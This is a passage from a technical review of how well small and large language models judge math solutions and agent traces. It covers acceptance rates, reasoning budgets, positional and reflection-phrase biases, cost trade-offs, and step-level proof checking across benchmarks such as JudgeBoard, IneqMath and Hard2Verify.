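*JUDGEBOARD* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave judges a single worked solution with no reference answer. This is harder than comparing two solutions because a lenient judge will accept wrong solutions. GPT-4o-mini, an instruction-tuned model, wrote the solutions to MATH problems in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. Each judge ended its written evaluation with "correct" or "wrong".

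The published percentages fit 257 correct and 243 wrong solutions. Pooling the three branches gives the acceptance rates below.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 100% | 94% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 99% | 86% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 96% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 96% | 61% | 0.67 |
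| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 98% | 76% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 95% | 70% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 96% | 59% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 98% | 61% | 0.68 |

All of these judges accepted more than half of the wrong solutions, and thinking made no consistent difference. The smallest one accepted almost everything.

The contrast with the previous two studies may arise because "thinking off" meant different things. Qwen3.5-4B had to give its verdict immediately, whereas the judges in Bi and colleagues' study wrote an evaluation first in both modes. A judge can solve a MATH problem while writing its evaluation, so a separate thinking trace may add little. If so, much of the gain on JudgeBench came from letting the judge do any reasoning at all before its verdict. Oddly, the 8-billion-parameter judge did worse than the one half its size, which suggests that something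 besides ability affected the scores.

How often judges accepted wrong solutions depended more on the problem set than on the judge's mode. Qwen3-4B accepted 16% of the wrong solutions to GSM8K problems but 73% of those to GSM-Plus, a set of GSM8K problems altered to make models fail. These percentages come from only 68 and 44 wrong solutions, respectively. Even the best of the 18 judges accepted 61% of the wrong GSM-Plus solutions, which is so high for grade-school arithmetic that some of the labels may be wrong.

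Combining several short evaluations improved judging, although one long reasoning trace had not. Bi and colleagues gave copies of the same model different roles, such as a "deductive" and a "robust" reasoner, and had them criticize each other's evaluations, revise their own and vote. With Qwen3-4B, the share of wrong MATH solutions accepted fell from 57% to 34%, and the group still accepted 98% of the correct ones.

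### When the judge has the reference answer

A judge with the reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, so it should need less reasoning of its own. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with 16 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and the full solution from an instruction-tuned "student" model, either Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.1-8B. It had either 10 or 8,192 tokens for its verdict.

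The eight datasets include three in mathematics (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH) and others in science and common sense. The table gives accuracy over all eight for the smaller Qwen3 and Phi-4 judges. The Qwen3 models ran with thinking on when they had 8,192 tokens.

| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
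| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct, 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, 3.8B | no verdicts | 83.3% |

Instruction-tuned and thinking judges with at least 4 billion parameters gained almost nothing from a longer reasoning budget. With the same budget, the instruction-tuned Phi-4-mini model did about four points better than the Phi-4-mini model trained to think.

Of the 13 judges that could work with both the 10-token budget and the long one, eight were more accurate on math with 10 tokens. The judges that benefited gained 2 to 7 points on individual datasets. On common-sense tasks, eight of the 13 did better with the long budget. Laddha and colleagues describe the math result as overthinking, since a judge that only has to match a number has little to work out.

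The difference in prompts is another possible explanation. The prompt for quick verdicts included the full solution but told judges to look only at the boxed final answer, while the other prompt had them reason step by step. A judge that goes through candidate C's solution step by step may well reject it for its faulty method, and answer matching counts that rejection as an error. The quick judges succeeded with instructions to use only the final answer, which agrees with VerifyBench, where trained judges with a reference gained little from the full trace.

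The best judges' overall accuracy of 92–97% on math datasets is also less impressive than it appears. Qwen2.5-32B got 95.5% of the GSM8K problems right and Llama-3.1-8B got 82.5%, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 89% on that dataset.

The prompt's instructions also affected verdicts more when the judge reasoned at greater length. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini-Instruct to be strict, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with the long budget but only from 88.2% to 86.9% with 10 tokens. The longer reasoning apparently led the model to reject more correct answers. Debate had helped judges without a reference, but it lowered accuracy slightly in this setting. Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% when debating copies of itself and 87.8% alone.

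### Style of thinking and amount of thinking

To separate the effect of a judge's training from that of its token budget, an experimenter needs to compare instruction-tuned and thinking judges with the same budget. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) makes this comparison for judges of computer programs. Each judge saw two to five programs written by the same generator for the same task. Exactly one program passed every test, and the judge had to pick it without running any of them.

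All the judges were trained with reinforcement learning, some starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and others from thinking models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The budget is the maximum amount of reasoning a judge could write during training.

| Judge size | Instruction-tuned, 4,000 tokens | Thinking, 4,000 tokens | Thinking, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.4% | 37.8% | 44.4% |
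| 7 billion | 50.1% | 51.3% | 65.1% |
| 14 billion | 54.3% | 62.7% | 80.5% |

Random choice would score 32.1%. With equal reasoning budgets, thinking models scored at most 2.4 points higher than instruction-tuned models at the two smaller sizes and 8.4 points higher at the largest. Quadrupling the budget improved every judge's score, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gained nearly 14 points. For small judges, the amount of reasoning mattered more than whether they had started out as thinking models.

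On the hardest lists, the wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests, so they closely resembled the right one. Thinking judges scored five points higher than instruction-tuned ones there at the smallest size, and eight points higher at 7 billion parameters. But when Venkatkrishna and colleagues disguised the programs to mislead the judges, the 7-billion-parameter thinking judge did eight points worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart with 4,000 tokens and nearly 13 points better with 16,000.

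These judges read programs of 200 to 300 tokens on average, without the generator's reasoning, so their extra thinking made up for how little they were shown. But a judge can check a program step by step, which it can't do with a boxed answer, so the benefits of a longer thinking budget may differ in mathematics.

### Phrases that sound like reflection

A judge that reads full thinking traces encounters many phrases such as "wait, let me check that again". *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2025) found that such phrases can affect a verdict even when they contribute nothing to the reasoning.

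Wang and colleagues first tested the order of the responses. On one set of human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the humans 60% of the time when the preferred response came first and 85% when it came last. They suspected that thinking models treat earlier text as working and later text as the conclusion, because their training examples follow that pattern. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The phrase contained no information about either response, but it shifted the DeepSeek judges further toward the later one. They call this superficial reflection bias.

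DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a thinking trace, also showed the effect, so it isn't specific to thinking judges. Its preference for the later response was larger to begin with (39% agreement against 93% on the same set). Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that teaches the pattern.

The evidence for mathematics is indirect because the phrase test used human preferences and large models. On multiple-choice math questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 97% of the time with the options in their usual order and 96% when the correct one came last, so order hardly matters when the model can work out the answer. Small judges often can't work it out, but thinking does seem to protect them from some irrelevant features. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response in reasoning pairs, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 95% of the time with thinking on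 and 88% with it off.

If the bias does extend to math, full traces would give it many chances to affect a judge. At the rates Mallappa found in MATH-500 traces, an 18,000-token trace has more than a hundred words like "wait". Suppose a model counts 12 divisors, then writes "wait, let me reconsider" and settles on 6. A judge that treats the result after such a phrase as more careful would lean toward 6. When a judge compares a thinking model's trace with an instruction-tuned model's plain solution, the bias could also favor the trace, regardless of which is right.

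An experimenter can control for the order of candidates by showing the judge each pair in both orders. This doesn't control for phrases inside a trace, and warning the judge about them in a prompt may not help either, since a system prompt that warned judges about position changed average accuracy by no more than two points. Showing the judge only the write-up removes most of these phrases, along with the rest of the trace.

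### Reading a long trace or solving afresh

Whether it is cheaper for a judge to read the candidates' reasoning or to solve the problem itself depends mainly on the number of candidates. For example, a judge might be given eight thinking-mode solutions from Qwen3-4B to an AIME 2024 problem, each 18,000 tokens long. Assume that the problem statement is 150 tokens, a boxed answer 10, a write-up 550 and a verdict 10, and that the judge would need as many tokens to solve the problem as the generator did. Subramanian lists GPT-5.6 at $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, so writing a token costs six times as much as reading one.

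| What the judge does | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each full trace and gives a verdict | 145,200 | 80 | $0.29 |
| Reads each full trace and thinks for 3,319 tokens | 145,200 | 26,632 | $0.61 |
| Reads each write-up and thinks for 3,319 tokens | 5,600 | 26,632 | $0.33 |
| Solves the problem again for each boxed answer | 1,280 | 144,080 | $1.73 |
| Solves it once and compares all eight boxed answers | 1,510 | 18,080 | $0.22 |

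Solving afresh for every candidate is by far the most expensive method, and solving once is the cheapest. With a single candidate, reading wins easily, at under 4 cents against about 22. If a trace has *L* tokens, a fresh solution takes *S* tokens and writing costs *r* times as much as reading, then solving once is cheaper when the number of candidates exceeds

*r* × *S* / *L*.

With *r* = 6 and *S* = *L*, the two methods break even at six candidates.

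Someone who runs a small judge on their own hardware faces a different trade-off. Reading a token and writing one take roughly the same amount of computation, so writing one new solution takes about as much as reading one trace. But a model reads many tokens at once and writes them one at a time, so writing takes much longer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote about 28 tokens a second on Subramanian's laptop, and at that speed an 18,000-token solution takes more than ten minutes.

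A quick verdict also saves proportionally less when the candidate is long. Laddha and colleagues put the saving from generating 10 tokens instead of 8,192 at close to 800-fold, which would be right if input tokens were free. At the prices above, the saving is about 90-fold with a 500-token prompt and less than fourfold with an 18,000-token trace in the prompt, even if the judge would otherwise use all 8,192 tokens.

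Subramanian tested solving each question only once, using questions with a single correct answer and 16 candidate responses each. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question, and a decision model checked every response against it. The 14 decision models picked a correct response for 87–93% of the questions, and even Kev-4B reached 87%. When GPT-5.6 reasoned about each response separately, it picked a correct one for 91%. Jev, one of the decision models, cost half a cent per question, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6.

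The reference in that experiment came from a model far stronger than a small judge. When a small judge writes its own reference and gets the answer wrong, it misjudges every correct candidate. If the judge and the generator are the same model, the judge's reference is also no better than a ninth candidate, and a majority vote over all nine would make fuller use of it. Writing a reference helps more when the judge is stronger than the generator or makes different mistakes.

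Reading a full reasoning trace can also hurt a small judge, because small models lose accuracy on long inputs. In a test of pairs that came with long documents, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to about 58% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81% at both lengths. This result may not carry over to reasoning traces, and a judge that writes before answering may cope better than one that answers in a single pass. But a single AIME trace from Qwen3-4B is more than twice as long as the 8,000-token inputs.

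## Candidates with the same answer and different reasoning

In the divisor problem, candidates A and C both give 12 as their boxed answer, but only A's method is sound. C leaves out the zero exponents and then doubles its total without justification. A judge that reads only the boxed answers gets the same text for both candidates, so it can't distinguish them, no matter how capable it is or how long it reasons.

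### Why a better judge doesn't help

When a judge sees only the question and the boxed answer, its chance of accepting a candidate depends on nothing else. A and C share both, so

P(accepts A) − P(accepts C) = 0.

A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run may accept A and reject C, but it is equally likely to do the reverse. If it has to pick the better of the two, only their order in the prompt can bias its choice.

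The same is true of any view that removes the difference between two candidates, such as a summary that describes both A and C as "counting exponents gives 12".

### When the reasoning matters

None of this is a problem under answer matching, which counts both A and C as correct.

Judging by the final answer is a problem for proofs, where the question often states the result and there may be no answer to box. The benchmark in Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* checks the final answer if a problem has one. If a problem asks for a proof, judges mark the written argument against individual criteria. A teacher who gives marks for working also needs to assess the reasoning. So does a developer choosing training examples, because a model that learns C's method will get the wrong answer for most other numbers.

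Lucky answers are more common when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of six-option questions with sound reasoning and guesses the rest. It will guess correctly on nearly 12% of the set, so more than a quarter of its right answers will lack sound reasoning.

### IneqMath: right answers from unsound steps

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often models reach right answers without a sound argument. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new test problems written by medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem turns a proof into a question with a checkable answer, where the model has to find the best constant for an inequality or choose the relation between two expressions from six options.

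One problem of this type asks for the smallest *C* such that *abc* + *bcd* + *cde* + *dea* + *eab* ≤ *C* for any five positive numbers that add up to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini argued that the expression stays the same when the variables rotate, so its maximum must occur when all five are equal. This gives the right answer, 5, but an expression with this symmetry can have its maximum elsewhere, so o4-mini only guessed where the maximum was.

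Five judges assess each solution. One compares the solution's answer with the reference answer, and the other four each look for one kind of fault in the steps. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on about 80 solutions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, taking a "positive" to be a solution without the fault, because only that reading fits the calculation judge's scores with how rarely it objected on the test set.

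| Judge | Fault it looks for | Sound solutions rejected | Faulty solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy case | Generalizing from a few examples | 1 of 38 | 6 of 42 |
| Logical gap | Unjustified claims and skipped steps | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Approximation | Rounded values in place of exact ones | 1 of 41 | 2 of 39 |
| Calculation | Arithmetic errors, checked by running code | 1 of 47 | 22 of 32 |

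Three of the step judges agree closely with the human labels. The calculation judge misses most errors, even though arithmetic is easy for a program to check. It first has to copy each calculation out of the solution, and in the failure Sheng and colleagues describe, it didn't copy out the incorrect one.

They also tried a single judge that assessed the answer and all four kinds of fault at once. It agreed poorly with the human labels, which is why they split the task. Part of the improvement may have come from the choice of models, since they tried up to eight for each narrow judge and kept a good one. They chose the models using the same solutions they used to measure agreement, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high.

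The choice of judge model matters much more for checking steps than for checking final answers. GPT-4o mini made no mistakes when judging final answers, but it rejected 25 of 39 sound solutions when looking for logical gaps.

The next table shows how a selection of generators did with a limit of 10,000 tokens.

| Generator | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
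|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 3.0% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.5% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

A judge that checked only the boxed answers, and made no mistakes, would accept 143 of Grok 3 mini's 200 solutions, but only 12 of those passed all the step judges. It would also rank Grok 3 mini far above o3, even though o3 wrote more than three times as many sound solutions.

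Overly strict judges can't explain much of this gap. If the four step judges make their mistakes independently, a sound solution has about a 91% chance of passing all of them. Guessing among the six options isn't the main cause either. Across all the models, 47.4% of solutions to the best-constant problems had the right answer, but only 4.5% had both the right answer and sound reasoning throughout.

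The text available to the judges may explain more. OpenAI's models return a write-up without their full reasoning, so a judge can't tell whether the model skipped a step or worked it out and left it out. A proof should be judged by its write-up, and the prompt asked for rigorous steps, but these scores don't show that the hidden reasoning had as many gaps.

The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The token limit also lowered some of the scores. With more tokens, o3 leveled off at around 31% sound solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 43% on a sample of 40 problems. According to the IneqMath leaderboard, which accepts results from newer models, evaluating 200 solutions typically costs around $25, or about 12 cents each.

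### Hard2Verify: checking proofs step by step

IneqMath's judges look for known kinds of flaws. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the more general task of judging whether each step in a proof is correct. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, some of the strongest models of the time, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. Only 42 of the 200 were correct throughout.

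A step that relies on an earlier error is labeled wrong even if its own logic is valid. A judge given only the end of a proof can't reproduce these labels, because the steps it is given may rest on an error in the missing part.

Each judge read the problem and the whole written proof, but not the generator's thinking or an official solution. The table counts a proof as accepted only if the judge accepted every step. The Qwen3 models ran with thinking enabled.

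| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 43% | 90% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 64% | 86% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 62% | 98% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 97% | 85% | 90% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84% | 87% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 72% | 44% | 18% |

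Nearly all of these judges accept correct steps, and they differ mainly in how many wrong ones they accept. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepts wrong steps slightly more often than correct ones. Qwen3-8B does much better than the instruction-tuned model nine times its size, though it is also newer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores steps instead of writing an assessment, rejects most wrong proofs but also more than half of the correct ones.

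A small judge can see the full argument and still miss the flaw. Wrong proofs in this set have about five wrong steps on average. If Qwen3-8B missed each one independently 62% of the time, it would miss all five in only about one proof in ten. It accepted four in ten of the wrong proofs, so its misses must cluster in the same proofs. The labeling rule makes this likely, since a judge that overlooks the first error will probably accept the steps that follow from it.

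Finding that first error is harder still. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to locate it, GPT-5 named the right step for 63% of the wrong proofs and Qwen3-8B for 23%. They also examined proofs that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B had wrongly accepted, and found that it had accepted claims the proofs hadn't fully justified. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro had made a general claim but proved it for only one input.

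GPT-OSS-20B judged proof steps more accurately when it reasoned more. Pandit and colleagues score a judge by the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate for correct steps and its rejection rate for wrong ones, and the model's score rose from 60% at the lowest reasoning setting to 71% at the highest. At the lowest setting, majority votes over up to 16 assessments barely improved on a single assessment. The researchers suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so several quick assessments can't replace a careful one.

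### Comparing two traces that are both right

Sometimes both arguments reach the right answer and the judge must decide which is better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, using thinking traces from Qwen3, GPT-OSS and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They kept only traces with correct answers, because a wrong answer tended to outweigh everything else when a judge compared two traces.

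They use four criteria.

| | Efficiency | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | Doesn't reopen finished branches or repeat checks | Stays coherent and keeps to the problem |
| Single step | Is concise and does something useful | Is valid, justified and consistent |

Before comparing two traces, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each into a branching graph that shows which earlier steps each step builds on. For the two whole-trace criteria, it compares short summaries of the parts of each graph. For the two single-step criteria, it compares the original text of the steps that lead to the final answer, without the side branches. It then combines the four results into an overall preference. Zhang and colleagues repeated every comparison with the traces in both orders and discarded ties and inconsistent results.

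Three human experts and three other models then compared 400 of the remaining pairs. Leaving out ties, agreement with DeepSeek's preference was 90.0% for the human experts, 93.0% for GPT-5.4, 89.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are high for a judgment of quality, but DeepSeek had a clear and stable preference on all of these pairs, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower.

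Agreement on which trace is better also doesn't imply agreement on which is sound. Two of the four criteria reward efficiency, so a judge that simply preferred shorter traces might do well. Candidate C's short, faulty solution could beat a long, careful one on both.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also compared the raw traces, using the same four criteria it had applied to their graphs. It matched its graph-based preference on 1,176 of 1,497 pairs, called 232 ties and chose the other trace in 89. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in organization are hard to see in a long, unstructured text. But the result shows only that the model sometimes reaches different verdicts from raw traces and graphs, and doesn't establish which verdicts are better.

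A small model can learn these preferences. After training on 103,000 pairs, a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 88.6% of the preferences from the raw trace alone. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had no such training, matched 46.3%, close to chance. The trained judge also helped select correct answers, although its training data contained no wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues then used its scores to train other models. Ordinary outcome rewards treat A and C alike, giving each a reward of 1. They replaced this with

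reward = *v* × (0.8 + 0.2 × *q*),

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the judge's score for the reasoning, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A right answer then earns between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the model argued for it. Compared with outcome rewards alone, this raised the average math score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 44.0% to 46.0%.

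### What the judge sees and what it is asked

A judge given the full trace may still ignore a faulty step if its instructions cover only the answer. To find out whether a judge missed a fault because of the material it was given or its instructions, an experimenter has to vary the two separately. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* for judges of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

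The setting is a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each request correctly, and a program then copies that run and introduces a single fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged, just as C's errors leave the boxed answer unchanged. Each faulty run is paired with a correct one, so Mohammadi could subtract the rate at which the judge objects to correct runs from the rate at which it objects to faulty ones. This difference is 0 if the judge can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can.

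A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply objected to between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, and to their correct twins equally often. Without the subtraction, its objections to the faulty runs would have looked like partial success. When Mohammadi later reran the test on newer software, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the difference was still 0.

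Mohammadi then combined two views with two instructions. The table gives the difference for faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What the judge sees | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction could make up for leaving out the steps. When the judge had the steps, it did better if it was also told to check them. With the narrower instruction, it caught every improper refund but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool.

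Checking the steps didn't make the judge check the reply. The judge that saw and checked every step scored only 0.18 on another kind of fault, an invented promise added to the reply. The mathematical equivalent would be a sound derivation of 12 that ends by boxing 6. IneqMath guards against this with a separate judge for the final answer.

For math judges, the same design would have four conditions, shown here for candidates A and C.

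| What the judge sees | Asked whether the answer is right | Asked whether the reasoning is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer | Should accept both | Can't tell A from C |
| Full trace | Should accept both | Should accept A and reject C |

A judge that rejects C after reading its full trace is wrong under one question and right under the other. The same ambiguity affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's extra rejections of correct answers in Tu and colleagues' experiment, and the lower scores of some of Laddha and colleagues' judges when they reasoned for longer. A study may find that full traces don't help because the researchers didn't ask the judge to check them.

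Mohammadi's scores won't carry over to mathematics. The faults were artificial, and in some cases the reply gave an extra clue by stating a different refund from the one the agent had issued. When a model ran the support desk itself, the judge that checked every step caught 6 of 13 faulty runs, compared with 44 of 50 artificial faults of the same general kind. Pandit and colleagues chose not to insert errors into proofs for a similar reason. A math study could instead look for natural pairs, in which one generator reaches the same right answer once by a sound method and once by a faulty one, though someone would have to read the solutions to find them.
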